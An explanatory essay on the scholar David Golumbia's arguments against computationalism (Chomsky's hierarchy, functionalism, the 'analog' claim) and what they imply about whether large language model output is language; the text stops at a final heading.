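# David Golumbia on large language models, language and meaning

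## Who was David Golumbia, and what did he write about language and computers?

David Golumbia (1963–2023) was an American scholar of literature and digital media who wrote about computers as part of culture. He had a doctorate in English, worked in software for about ten years, and taught at the University of Virginia and then at Virginia Commonwealth University. In his first book, *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), he argued against the idea that mind and language are fundamentally kinds of computation.

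Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, look like a hard case for that position because they are computer programs that write fluent prose. Golumbia died less than ten months after ChatGPT's public release at the end of November 2022, so most of what his work implies about LLMs has to come from things he wrote before they existed.

### Career

Golumbia took a BA at Oberlin College and a PhD at the University of Pennsylvania, according to his staff page at Virginia Commonwealth University. A short biography on Platform.coop lists the doctorate as English, 1999. In *The Digital in the Humanities*, an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he recalled that as a graduate student he was drawn to analytic philosophy, which works through logic and close argument, when few literary critics cared for it. He said much of that philosophy had to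 do with making computational models of things, "especially the brain". On the podcast Parallax Views, he discussed the philosopher Hilary Putnam and why he had become critical of the computational model of mind.

As Golumbia was finishing at Penn, he went to work for a financial software firm on Wall Street. According to a University of Virginia notice (2009), he was a software designer for more than ten years. Auerbach writes in *Cultural Illogic*, a hostile review of Golumbia's 2009 book, that he was a product manager at Dow Jones for ten. Golumbia himself described roles in both product management and software development, which fits both accounts.

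The Virginia notice recommends the book partly for "a programmer's knowledge of computers", but Auerbach found its technical passages badly uninformed, especially those on object-oriented programming and on XML, a standard for marking up text. Golumbia's ten years in the software trade are decent evidence that he knew how companies make and use software. They are weaker evidence that he understood neural networks, since financial software in the 1990s had little to do with that research.

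He began writing about digital culture while still on Wall Street, during the first internet bubble, and got his first academic job in 2003, at the University of Virginia. The university hired him as a "digital humanist", one of the first by his account. He soon fell out with that field, which he thought was pushing political and cultural criticism out of English departments. By 2009 he was an assistant professor of English, media studies and linguistics. He moved to Virginia Commonwealth University in 2010, as the university recorded in *Community mourns the passing of colleague and friend, David Golumbia* (2023), and taught there until he died of cancer on 14 September 2023.

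### His background in linguistics

Golumbia's job title at Virginia included the word "linguistics", but he didn't describe himself as a linguist by training. In *Digital Humanities and/as White Supremacy*, a published conversation with the medievalist Dorothy Kim, he called them both English professors "by training" and described his earlier work on Indigenous languages as work done with linguists. A 2010 review in American Scientist, however, called him a linguist and a specialist in minority and endangered languages.

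In the mid-2000s, Golumbia was one of three lead investigators on a project to document Arapesh, a family of endangered languages in Papua New Guinea. According to the grant application, *Arapesh Grammar and Digital Language Archive*, by Dobrin, Golumbia and Pitti, the linguist Lise Dobrin had lived for fifteen months in an Arapesh-speaking village and collected the data. Golumbia brought his years in software, his writing on the cultural politics of linguistic theories, and his experience on the East Cree Language Web, a Canadian site that presented all its information in the Cree writing system and added recorded speech. The archive's page *About the Archive* confirms that the project won its grant, which came from a US federal programme for endangered languages.

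He also published in linguistics journals. *Books by David Golumbia*, a web listing of his papers, has abstracts of two such articles, both of which make arguments about linguistic theories rather than describe a language. The first, from 2004, uses "nonconfigurationality", grammarians' term for languages whose sentences are hard to represent with the usual tree diagrams of nested phrases, to ask how modern theorists interpret languages unlike their own. The second, "Minimalism Is Functionalism" (2010), argues that in his later work Noam Chomsky, the linguist who made the search for a universal grammar central to the field, quietly adopted many assumptions of rival schools. Linguists call those schools "functionalism". The term is largely unrelated to functionalism in the philosophy of mind, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, so that a suitable machine could have them.

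Golumbia was a critic of linguistics who read a good deal of it and helped on documentation projects. He had no doctorate in the field, so his arguments about language don't carry a linguist's authority and need to be judged on their merits. Nor should they be dismissed because he was an English professor.

Golumbia's experience with the projects may bear on his later views. He told Kim that the people working on endangered languages split into two camps. Some, mostly academics, wanted an accurate record and regarded the languages as already dead. Others thought that recording a language made little sense apart from helping people go on speaking it. Golumbia plainly sympathized with the second camp, and he added that even for scholarly purposes a language is much better studied while people still speak it. He may have held a broader theory that a language exists in people speaking it and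 a record preserves only a trace, but this is a guess, since he did not draw that conclusion in the conversation.

### Two senses of computationalism

Golumbia used the word "computationalism" throughout his work, and more broadly than philosophers do. In philosophy, it is the view that thinking is a form of computing. On this view, a mind reasons, remembers and understands by carrying out operations on internal states, much as a program does, and the brain happens to be the hardware.

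In Golumbia's wider sense, the term means the belief that computation can account for mind, language and society. American Scientist summarized it as the view that computation can explain and manage most human and social experience, including our worst social problems. The notice from the University of Virginia calls it a "nearly invisible ideology" that shapes how people think about matters as large as globalization.

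A person can hold either view without the other. A neuroscientist may be convinced that the brain computes and still think that running a school by spreadsheet is a disaster, while a manager may run everything by spreadsheet and have no opinion about the brain. Golumbia rejected both views. One of Auerbach's better complaints is that the 2009 book sometimes uses "computation" to mean something specific, the rule-based and symbolic approach of logic and early artificial intelligence, and sometimes to mean a loose collection of cultural troubles that happen to involve computers.

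If Golumbia was right that belief in computation serves governments and large corporations, that would be a reason to look harder at the belief, but it would not show that thinking is not computing. Talking with Kim about the origins of the digital humanities, Golumbia himself warned against "genetic fallacies", which means judging an idea by where it came from. The same warning applies to anyone using his work to think about LLMs. Evidence that a system concentrates power in a few companies does not show that it understands nothing, or the reverse, because the first claim is about society and the second is about language and mind.

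### The writings that matter here

Five of Golumbia's works bear on the subject, in very different degrees.

- *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (Harvard University Press, 2009) is his main argument against computationalism, covering mind and language in its first half and culture and politics in its second.
- "The Science of Language and the Language of Science: Chomsky's Cartesianism" (2015), an article in the journal *diacritics*, disputes Chomsky's claim that his linguistics is a natural science.
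- "The Great White Robot God: Artificial General Intelligence and White Supremacy" connects Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for human-level AI with far-right ideas about race and IQ.
- "ChatGPT Should Not Exist" (December 2022) is an essay on the chatbot that OpenAI had released a few weeks before or less.
- *Cyberlibertarianism: The Right-Wing Politics of Digital Technology* (University of Minnesota Press, 2024), published after his death, criticizes the belief that digital technology is or should be beyond the reach of democratic governments.

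The 2009 book is the most important of Golumbia's works for questions about language. Four of its eight main chapters are about mind and language, according to the table of contents at the bookseller Powell's. They cover Chomsky, functionalism in philosophy, "linguistic computationalism" and computational semantics, which is the attempt to represent meanings in a form that a computer can process. Auerbach estimated that a quarter of the book is about Chomsky. The tone is combative. *David Golumbia, In Memoriam* (De Vries and Lovink, 2023) quotes Golumbia describing computationalist linguistics as "driven by a furious need to show that computers can take over language".

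The 2015 article continues Golumbia's criticism of Chomsky on different grounds. According to an abstract in *Books by David Golumbia* that matches the article in subject, Chomsky's idea of science is narrow and disputed, and leaves out much ordinary scientific practice, particularly the direct empirical study of everyday social and mental life. This criticism of his method applies oddly to LLMs, because they learn from the kind of everyday usage that Chomsky set aside.

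Golumbia's *Metadiversity*, a smaller piece, deals with the dominance of English, and specifically a highly standardized English, on digital networks. It belongs with the Cree and Arapesh work, and it raises the question of whose language is in the data, which also applies directly to LLMs.

### How little he wrote about LLMs

Only one of these works, the essay "ChatGPT Should Not Exist", has a language model in its title. The podcast Tech Won't Save Us gives the essay's title and month of publication in the notes to an episode about Golumbia's last book. What follows does not report the essay's argument at first hand and quotes only its title.

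The essay's title shows that Golumbia opposed ChatGPT, but we can't infer from it why he did or what he thought about LLMs and meaning. Someone could want ChatGPT gone because it spreads falsehoods, harms teaching or enriches the wrong people, and still think it understands English perfectly well. Someone could also think it understands nothing and consider it a harmless convenience.

*Cyberlibertarianism* is about the politics of regulation, not LLMs, and Golumbia had been working on it for years before ChatGPT. According to Gerard (2023), a writer on cryptocurrency and a friend of his, Golumbia wrote in August 2023 that he had been very ill for about two months and that the book was "almost finished". Paris Marx (2023), in *Roundup remembering David Golumbia*, reported that his editors would complete it. Golumbia had very little time to write a considered response to LLMs, even if he wanted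 to.

The 2009 book is limited in a different way, because it came out before present-day LLMs and mainly criticizes systems that follow explicit rules and symbols. Auerbach noticed that Golumbia seemed to regard connectionism, the neural-network approach to artificial intelligence, as less politically suspect than the symbolic approach. LLMs are neural networks, and nobody wrote down the rules of language for them, so an argument against writing down those rules may or may not apply to them.

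According to American Scientist, Golumbia says early in the book that he will confine himself to critique and will not set out an alternative account of language, mind and culture. Readers who want to test an LLM against his theory of meaning will therefore have to infer that theory from his objections to other people's theories.

### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works with tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given some text, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. For example, after "She filled the kettle to make some", a model might give "tea" a probability of 0.70, "coffee" 0.20 and "soup" 0.03 (these figures are invented), and very low probabilities to other tokens, such as "gravel". The program then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and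 repeats the calculation on the longer text. Writing a paragraph takes a hundred or more of these steps.

The probabilities come from training. The network starts with random internal numbers, called parameters. The training program feeds it real text, checks what probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual penalty for a poor prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual token, −ln *p*. If the next word was "tea", the penalty is about 0.36 for a model that gave it 0.70 and about 4.6 for a model that gave it 0.01. Over a very large body of text, the most efficient way to keep the penalty low is to learn spelling, grammar, common facts, styles of writing and much else. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable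 results, so that it follows instructions.

Arguments about what an LLM lacks, if anything, usually start from the difference between form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, the marks on a page or the sounds in the air, and meaning is what people use it to convey. The text in an LLM's training data is form, and the linguist Emily Bender based her well-known criticism of LLMs on that fact.

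Form does carry traces of meaning, however. According to the distributional hypothesis, words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Tea" and "coffee" both turn up after "a cup of" and near "milk", and someone who knew neither word could guess from this that they have something in common. An LLM picks up such patterns on an enormous scale. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to tokens that people use in similar ways. The hypothesis describes a tendency with familiar exceptions, such as "hot" and "cold", which appear in nearly the same contexts but have opposite meanings. It also doesn't imply that the pattern of use *is* the meaning, which is a much stronger claim.

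The patterns might leave out grounding, the connection between words and the things, experiences or practices they are about. The Arapesh project illustrates this well, although Golumbia did not use it that way. Dobrin and colleagues list among their materials 320 handwritten pages of text in one Arapesh dialect. Dobrin had annotated the text in Tok Pisin, the common language of the region, and checked it with native speakers in the villages. Arapesh sorts its nouns into classes largely by how they sound, and other words in the sentence have to agree with the noun's class, so a patient reader with only the Arapesh text could work out much of this system from form alone. The reader could also find groups of words that appear in similar contexts. But without the annotations and the villagers, it is hard to see how the reader would ever learn that a certain word means a kind of food, or that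 a certain story establishes who owns a piece of land. LLMs learn from trillions of words, including many translations, definitions and explanations, and people disagree about whether that much text can substitute for the help the villagers gave Dobrin.

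## Why did Golumbia deny that human language is a kind of computation?

Golumbia stated his thesis early in *The Cultural Logic of Computation*, in a passage that Mark Liberman quotes at length in *Is Language "Analog"?* (2016). He wrote that thinking, language, social life and politics are all mostly "analog in nature", even if computation can describe part of each. By "analog" he meant that they are matters of degree, fuzzy and rarely exact. He held that rules capture part of language but leave most of it out.

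Along with this claim about language, the book makes a political claim that the belief in formalizing language (describing it completely by exact rules) serves institutions that want control over people. Golumbia often did not separate the two claims. In a sentence that de Vries and Lovink quote, he accused computationalist linguists of wanting to show that whatever cannot be formalized, and is therefore "difficult to control mechanically", has little value or interest. But the two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

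### Is language analog?

An analog quantity varies continuously, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer, while a digital one takes separate values, like the count on an abacus. Liberman, a computational linguist and phonetician at the University of Pennsylvania, called Golumbia's assumption that language is analog "profoundly mistaken" in a post on the blog Language Log. His reason, which Bill Benzon quotes in *Analog vs. Digital* (2016), is that crucial aspects of speech and language do not vary continuously.

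Vocabulary is the clearest case. As Lindblom (2013) explains, people build words by recombining a small number of discrete units called phonemes. "Bin" and "pin" differ in one phoneme. A speaker can make a sound partway between *b* and *p*, and a listener may be unsure which word it was, but English has no third word with a meaning between the two.

Golumbia has some support from phonetics. Lindblom says that the physical signal of natural speech varies enormously and that its units are never clearly marked. Port and Leary go further in *Against Formal Phonology*, arguing that decades of research have found no universal inventory of speech sounds and that some sound categories within a single language overlap heavily. That is a serious problem for linguists who assume that every language draws on a fixed stock of sounds. But "bin" and "pin" are still two words, and Liberman seems to me to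 have the better case on the claim as Golumbia worded it.

A worse problem is that "analog" isn't the opposite of "computational". Engineers built analog computers, and the earliest uses of "analog" in this sense that Liberman found in the Oxford English Dictionary, starting with a diary entry from 1941, are about two types of computing machine. Benzon adds that engineers have put enormous effort into digital approximations of analog things. A program can also handle fuzzy words by giving them numbers, such as rating a man of 178 centimetres as "tall" to degree 0.4. So language could be as gradable as Golumbia said and still be a kind of computation.

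This criticism weakens Golumbia's claim that human language is not a kind of computation, because it removes his most general reason for it. But it doesn't prove that language is a kind of computation, just as meteorologists' ability to compute good approximations of storms doesn't prove that a storm is a computation.

### Chomsky's hierarchy of formal languages

Golumbia's longest argument concerns Noam Chomsky. In the 1950s Chomsky treated a language as a set of strings, and a grammar as a finite list of rules that generates all the strings in the set and no others. Here is a grammar with two rules, where the arrow means "may become" and S is the starting symbol:

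- S → ab
- S → aSb

Using the first rule alone gives "ab". Using the second rule once and then the first gives "aabb", and using the second rule twice and then the first gives "aaabbb". The rules generate infinitely many strings, each with some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, and never generate "aab" or "ba".

English has a similar pattern. "The rat died" can grow into "the rat the cat chased died", and then into "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died", with three nouns followed by three verbs. Hardly anyone can follow the last sentence in conversation. Chomsky counted such sentences as grammatical anyway and blamed the difficulty on the limits of human memory.

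He then ranked grammars by the kinds of rules they allow.

| Type | What a rule may do | A language it can generate |
|---|---|---|
| 3, regular | Replace one symbol with a letter, plus at most one more symbol after it | Any number of *a*'s, then any number of *b*'s |
| 2, context-free | Replace one symbol with any string, whatever its neighbours | *n* *a*'s, then *n* *b*'s |
| 1, context-sensitive | Replace a symbol only between given neighbours, without shortening the string | *n* *a*'s, then *n* *b*'s, then *n* *c*'s |
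| 0, unrestricted | Replace any string of symbols with any other | Any set of strings that a computer with unlimited memory could list |

Each step up the hierarchy adds languages that the type below can't generate, and the proof for the lowest step is short. A Type 3 grammar is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of internal states, say *k*, and no other memory. If the machine reads strings of *a*'s of *k* + 1 different lengths, two of those lengths, *i* and *j*, must leave it in the same state, because it has only *k* states. From there it will respond identically to whatever comes next. So if it accepts *i* *a*'s followed by *i* *b*'s, it will also accept *j* *a*'s followed by *i* *b*'s, which isn't in the language of the two rules above. Therefore no Type 3 grammar can generate exactly that language.

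Chomsky argued along these lines that English needs more than a Type 3 grammar, and later linguists found constructions in Swiss German that need slightly more than a Type 2 grammar. All of these results concern which sequences of words are possible, not what the sentences mean.

### Golumbia's charge against the hierarchy

Golumbia thought that the Chomsky hierarchy served an ideological purpose. Benzon's *Golumbia Fails to Understand Chomsky, Computation, and Computational Linguistics* (2016) quotes him as writing that Chomsky needed it to hold the languages of logic, and therefore of computers, "on the same plane with natural languages". Putting English and programming languages on one scale makes it easy to think of English as an untidy programming language, and then to expect a computer to master it.

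Golumbia knew that Chomsky did not expect this, and quoted his remark that machine translation had seemed to him "pointless as well as probably quite hopeless". Golumbia argued that computer scientists, a wider community of technically minded intellectuals, and the defence establishment that funded them had drawn the wrong lesson.

I don't think the charge works as an argument about language. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks sets of strings only by the rules needed to generate them. Ranking two sets this way doesn't make them the same kind of object, just as weighing a child and a suitcase on the same scale doesn't. Whether people were misled anyway is a historical question, and in the passage Benzon quotes, Golumbia speculates about what the defence establishment saw in Chomsky but cites no documents.

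Before anyone can place English on the scale, they have to treat it as a set of strings with a sharp boundary. Golumbia's remarks about fuzziness are much more persuasive against this step than against the mathematics that follows. Speakers disagree about which sentences are acceptable, and a string leaves out who is talking to whom and why.

Benzon, who trained in the 1970s with David Hays, a founder of computational linguistics, had read only parts of the book, mainly the Chomsky chapter. His main complaint is that Golumbia confuses abstract computation with real computers. In the abstract, noughts and crosses and chess are equally trivial because both are finite, but in practice a child can master noughts and crosses while chess defeats brilliant people. Chomsky's grammars are also abstract, with no limits on time or storage, so a proof about them is little help in judging whether a real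 machine could translate a contract.

This weakens the claim about language, because "language is computation" can mean that an abstract grammar generates the sentences of English, that the brain carries out some procedure, or that an engineer could build a machine that talks. Evidence against one of these isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

Benzon also accuses Golumbia of confusing a formal hierarchy with a social one. Golumbia found it telling that Chomsky opposed hierarchies in politics but built one in linguistics, and he called hierarchy a "trope of ordered, striated power". Benzon replies that a Type 1 grammar has no authority over a Type 2 grammar. He is plainly right, but this weakens only Golumbia's political argument and doesn't settle whether English belongs in the hierarchy.

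Chomsky and Golumbia also agreed on more than the book's tone suggests. Chomsky distinguished the rules of a language from how people use them, and he liked to cite Descartes, who thought that a machine could never arrange words to suit every situation as people do. So neither man expected a grammar to predict what someone will say next. They disagreed about whether the rules are still the right subject for a science of language. Golumbia continued that dispute in his 2015 article on Chomsky's idea of science.

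### Functionalism and Hilary Putnam

If the mind is a computer, language is presumably one of the things it computes, so Golumbia also had to address functionalism in philosophy. *p. 59 on functionalism* (2023) transcribes the opening of his chapter on it. His account of the doctrine draws on Hilary Putnam, who had proposed that believing or wanting something is a computational state of the brain. Putnam also proposed that we could define such states as we define those of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

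A drinks machine shows how such a definition works. Suppose a drink costs a dollar and the machine takes only 50-cent coins. It then needs two states, one in which it waits for the first coin and one in which it waits for the second. A state counts as the second one if inserting a coin produces a drink and returns the machine to the first state. Gears, chips or a person inside the box could all implement it. In Putnam's early theory, believing that it's raining is a state of this sort in a far more complicated machine.

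Golumbia misdescribed functionalism when he wrote that, according to the theory, a close enough look at the brain would reveal a binary mechanism, probably an electrochemical one. The attraction of the theory was that the material doesn't matter. Nothing in it requires binary parts, so discovering that brains are not binary would not refute it. A functionalist doesn't have to be a computationalist either, since someone can hold that mental states are whatever plays a certain role and deny that they play it by computing.

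Putnam himself supports Golumbia's case better than the gloss does. Shagrir (2005) writes in *The Rise And Fall Of Computational Functionalism* that Putnam developed the theory in papers from 1960 to 1967, saw it become the received view, and was then largely responsible for its demise. Golumbia quotes from *Representation and Reality*, a 1988 book in which Putnam argued against his old position.

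One of Putnam's arguments there is that what a speaker means depends partly on other people and on the world, so a complete description of the computation in her head would not determine it. For example, a speaker might be unable to tell an elm from a beech and think of each simply as a large tree that loses its leaves. She still means elms when she says "elm", because the trees themselves differ and she relies on other speakers who can tell them apart.

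I think this argument supports Golumbia's conclusion much better than the one about analog and digital. It doesn't depend on fuzziness, and it locates meaning in a community of speakers, which fits his sympathy for people who wanted to keep endangered languages spoken, though that connection is my inference. But the argument concerns meaning, not the brain. A computationalist can accept all of it and reply that the speaker's brain is still computing, while the elms and the botanists also help determine what the speaker's words mean.

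Golumbia conceded that orthodox functionalism no longer dominated philosophy when he wrote. Putnam's change of mind isn't by itself evidence against functionalism, since he could have been right the first time.

### Computational linguistics and what rules leave out

Golumbia's chapter on computationalist linguistics goes back to Warren Weaver. According to Slater's *Crypto-Monolingualism*, Weaver chaired the American Applied Mathematics Panel in the Second World War and popularized Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. In an essay on translation, published in a 1955 collection, Weaver suggested treating a Russian text as an English text that somebody had put into code. This would understandably annoy Golumbia, who worked on Cree and Arapesh, because if every language is English in code, whatever is peculiar to Russian is only an obstacle to decoding.

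Golumbia went much further and called computational linguistics "almost indistinguishable from Chomskyan generativism". Benzon calls this nonsense, and the history supports him. Work on machine translation began before Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures* in 1957. Hays's group at the RAND Corporation analysed a Russian corpus that reached a million words, marking sentence structures by hand. The group used a grammar based on dependencies between words instead of Chomsky's phrases. A group at Berkeley built a Russian–English dictionary of 300,000 words and had yet another theory.

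Computational linguistics later moved further from Chomsky's rules. Green (2026), reviewing a history of language technology, describes IBM's Candide project, which used statistical methods to translate French into English although none of the researchers spoke French. If much of the field never depended on those rules, an argument against them can't refute it.

Golumbia declined to answer Benzon. In comments under Liberman's *Digital scholarship and cultural ideology* in July 2016, he said that he would not engage with hostile responses, but that he supported computational methods and liked them better in linguistics than in literature. He praised searchable collections of texts and a database of the world's languages. These views are consistent with his thesis, which allows computation a partial role, but they are hard to reconcile with treating the whole field as Chomsky's. He wrote the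 comments the day before Liberman's post on "analog", so he was not responding to it.

His chapter on linguistic computationalism takes up meaning, which computational semantics tries to put into logical notation. "Every student read a book" shows what the notation does well. The sentence can mean that each student read some book or other:

∀x (student(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ read(x, y)))

It can also mean that there is one book that they all read:

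∃y (book(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → read(x, y)))

Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", and changing their order changes the meaning. The formulas separate the readings exactly, but they don't show whether the speaker was praising the students or joking about how little they read.

A PopMatters review, also titled *The Cultural Logic of Computation*, quotes Golumbia's most interesting argument against formalization, which is that it is critical that people "can escape whatever formalization we manufacture". This is often true of language. If a website bans a list of words, its users invent spellings and euphemisms that aren't on the list, and if the site adds those, they invent more.

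But the conclusion depends on the order of the quantifiers, as with the students and the book. The example suggests that for every fixed set of rules, some usage falls outside it. It doesn't follow that some usage falls outside every set of rules, because somebody can always write a new set that includes the latest euphemism. Nor does it follow that no computation could keep up, since a program can revise its own rules. Golumbia's point works against anyone who thinks a finished rulebook could contain a living language. To show that language isn't computation at all, he would need to show that inventing new usage can't be computed, and the possibility of escape doesn't show that. His sentence may also have been partly a plea that we ought to keep the freedom to escape, in which case he didn't mean it as a proof.

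### The political claim

Golumbia's political claim is that belief in formal rules helps those who already have power. *American Scientist* reports his view that a "classification mania" has served authoritarian regimes and technocrats since the Enlightenment. *Playing with Rules* (2010), his reply to the critic Brian Lennon, explains part of how this works. It compares American conservatives who appeal to the original intent of the Constitution with Christians who read the Bible literally. In Golumbia's account, both groups insist that a text has one fixed meaning but in practice accept whatever interpretation those in power require.

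This suggests how he connected language and politics. If meaning depends on use and circumstances, then someone who announces a text's one correct meaning is exercising authority while claiming only to read it. That plausibly describes some judges. It's less clear whether it applies to linguists who write grammars, because a grammar of English doesn't determine what the Constitution means.

In the same reply, Golumbia accepted that Chomsky's political writing was authentically of the left, apologized if the book suggested otherwise, and said he had probably been wrong to use the word "institutional" for what he objected to. He still placed Chomsky's linguistics on the right, because Chomsky denied that politics conditions science and modelled linguistics on the hard sciences. He also suggested, acknowledging that it was a guess, that Chomsky's linguistic views would have many adherents in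 places like the RAND Corporation. The RAND group that Benzon describes had preferred a different grammar, though that was decades earlier.

Auerbach accuses Golumbia of arguing through guilt by association. His main example is a passage in which Golumbia notes that the Nazis used early IBM computing equipment to organize genocide, grants that genocide doesn't require computers, but still calls the link "provocative". The reviewer for American Scientist was friendlier but also objected to how quickly Golumbia moves from concentrated computing power to concentration camps. Auerbach is equally scathing about a passage that groups mechanist philosophers with conservatives and their opponents with liberals.

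These are fair complaints about the politics, but they don't bear on whether formal rules capture language. Auerbach comes closer when he says that Golumbia put Frege among the rationalists and Russell among their opponents, although both men helped to create the logic that computational semantics uses. But that mistake is still only about who believed what. A reader who commented on Auerbach's review complained, with some justification, that he never states the book's core argument.

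Benzon's remaining criticisms also concern the politics. Golumbia wrote that Chomsky's theories attracted mainly white men, but Benzon could find no evidence in support of this claim. Benzon counted the authors in Golumbia's own bibliography and got 81% men and 13% women, with the rest unclear, which suggests that such a proportion is weak evidence about anyone's theory. He also quotes Barbara Partee, who took her doctorate under Chomsky in the 1960s and describes linguistics as very welcoming to women relative to many fields.

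The funding of machine translation is the best test of the political story, because it involved real money. Golumbia speculated that the funding stopped in the late 1960s partly because of Vietnam and Chomsky's opposition to the war. The standard account, in a book that Golumbia listed, is that it stopped because the promised translations never arrived. The National Academy of Sciences set up a committee in 1964, which in 1966 in effect recommended moving the money from practical translation to the scientific study of language. The government stopped funding translation but didn't fund the science. Officials may well have wanted a machine that could take over language, as Golumbia thought, but in this case they gave up on it when it didn't work.

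## What does his argument imply about large language models?

Golumbia's view of language implies that an LLM doesn't use language as people do, however good its sentences are. But his recorded remarks on AI are mostly about something else.

### What Golumbia said about AI

The most direct record of his views is the notes to the Parallax Views episode on his essay "The Great White Robot God". The essay is about artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Golumbia called the popular conception of AI philosophically incoherent; the notes' examples of it are *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. He dismissed Ray Kurzweil's Singularity, the forecast that machine intelligence will rapidly grow far beyond ours, as crankery. He also argued that the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, fits with the alt-right,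 although Yudkowsky firmly distances himself from it.

The notes don't include Golumbia's reasons for calling the popular idea of artificial general intelligence incoherent. He also criticized the computational model of mind in the same conversation, so he probably meant that the popular idea treats a mind as a program. Even so, someone could think that artificial general intelligence makes no sense and still accept that a chatbot uses English.

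His 2016 interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books suggests a different worry, about education. He complained that digital humanists had little interest in close reading, and he called reading and writing "very important skills". Anyone with that opinion might dislike a program that reads and writes for students, regardless of what the program's words mean.

Golumbia's last book, *Cyberlibertarianism*, does not help answer this question because, according to Galloway's review, *The Uses of Disorder*, it overlooked AI. Galloway guesses that Golumbia left the subject out because it would have made a long book much longer. Galloway thinks AI fits the book's thesis anyway, since AI companies treat other people's writing as free raw material and resist regulation of it. This is Galloway's extension of the book, and it concerns ownership rather than meaning.

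### The argument, reconstructed

The following is a reconstruction from Golumbia's work on language. He did not write it in this form.

1. Human language is a practice that people carry on with one another in particular situations.
2. An LLM produces text by computing over records of that practice.
3. Computing over records of a practice is not taking part in it.
4. Words are language in the human sense only if they come from someone taking part in the practice.

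Conclusion: an LLM's output is not language in the human sense.

The argument is valid, but Golumbia's writings support some of its premises better than others. The first fits his sympathy for people who wanted to keep endangered languages spoken, and his insistence that language is rarely exact. The second describes LLMs, so it couldn't have come from the 2009 book. The third and fourth are guesses about what he would have said.

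Chess shows what is wrong with the third premise. A program that only analyses old games isn't playing chess, but one that answers each of an opponent's moves with a legal move is playing, even if it learned how from old games. Similarly, an LLM that has learned from old conversations also answers people in new ones.

A defender of Golumbia could reply that language is more like money. A counterfeit banknote may match a real one exactly and still not be money, because the central bank didn't issue it. Some uses of language also depend on their origin. "I promise to pay you on Friday" is worth very little if nobody owes the payment. But a correct definition of a triangle is correct wherever it comes from. The reconstructed argument is much more convincing about promises, apologies and eyewitness reports than about definitions.

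Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the more drastic conclusion that LLM outputs have no literal meaning. They argue that the outputs would need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have those intentions. Their argument doesn't need a premise about communities. They also accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs, so the outputs can be useful even if they are meaningless.

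One reply that they reject is awkward for Golumbia because it draws on Putnam's elm example, which gave him some of his best support. If the trees and the botanists help to determine what "elm" means, perhaps they also do so when an LLM prints the word, whatever is going on inside the machine. Golumbia's defender would have to say that only members of a community can borrow meanings from it, but the third premise was supposed to establish whether an LLM can be a member.

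### From rules to statistics

The 2009 book mainly attacked attempts to write language down as rules. *Golumbia Fails to Understand Chomsky, Computation, and Computational Linguistics* quotes a passage in which Golumbia complained that computational linguists took the computer's logical functions as their model of language "to begin with", then used the results to show that language is formal. This charge of circular reasoning doesn't fit LLMs well, since nobody builds a grammar into them.

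Golumbia could have dealt with statistical methods in 2009, because they were not new. Mitchell, in *Whether Something Works*, describes a heated debate over machine translation in the early 1990s. "Rationalists" translated with rules from linguistic theory, while "empiricists" followed IBM's statistical approach. The two camps staged a "medieval disputation" at a 1992 conference. According to Benzon, Golumbia's chapter on the field covers its earliest years and then skips more or less to the present.

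His point that language is fuzzy now counts against his argument, because LLMs work with graded probabilities, which suit a fuzzy language better than any grammar Chomsky wrote. The success of LLMs is decent evidence that Golumbia was right that language doesn't follow a rulebook, but it is also evidence that a machine can handle language without one.

Golumbia's political criticism applies more easily to large language models. Auerbach objected that neural networks, which Golumbia seemed to find less suspect than symbolic AI, already did much of the data mining that worried Golumbia. If so, his complaint about concentrated power should already have covered neural networks in 2009. Only the first premise of his argument about language remains, that language is a practice, and it never depended on how anyone programmed the machine.

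### Why Chomsky rejected LLMs too

Chomsky, the book's chief computationalist, also dismissed ChatGPT in a 2023 newspaper essay, "The False Promise of ChatGPT". Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, identify two main claims in the essay. One is that LLMs only predict patterns from vast amounts of data, without grasping causes or the principles of grammar, whereas children learn a language from relatively little data. The other is that LLMs lack the inborn faculty that lets humans learn some kinds of language and not others, so they can't tell a possible human language from an impossible one.

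Chomsky's objection is that an LLM has the wrong machinery. Building his universal grammar into a machine would address much of that objection, but it would not affect Golumbia's reconstructed argument, because the machine would still be computing and not taking part.

Chomsky's claim about impossible languages has the advantage of being testable. Wang and Ma trained small models on ordinary English and on two altered versions. One version reversed every sentence. The other inserted a negation at a position that depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words, which no human language is known to do. If LLMs can't distinguish possible languages from impossible ones, they should learn all three about equally well.

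GPT-2, a small early LLM, learned ordinary English best. Its final penalty for bad predictions was up to 2.25 times as high on the reversed sentences as on ordinary English. The odd-even rule was clearly harder to learn than English on a small set of simple sentences, but about as hard on a more varied collection. The LSTM, an older type of network, learned them all about equally well.

Reversing a sentence doesn't make it less predictable in principle. For a two-word sentence,

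P(first) × P(second | first) = P(second) × P(first | second),

where the bar means "given". Both sides equal the probability of the whole sentence, so a perfect predictor would pay the same total penalty in either direction. The gap must therefore come from the network, or from how the experiment prepared the text. This is some evidence against Chomsky, and Wang and Ma report that an earlier and larger study by Kallini and colleagues found a similar pattern. But they ran each condition only once, and learning a language less well is not the same as being unable to learn it, which is what Chomsky said of humans.

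None of this affects Golumbia's argument. An LLM could prefer human languages to impossible ones and still only be computing over records.

### "Machines speaking" in 2009 and 2026

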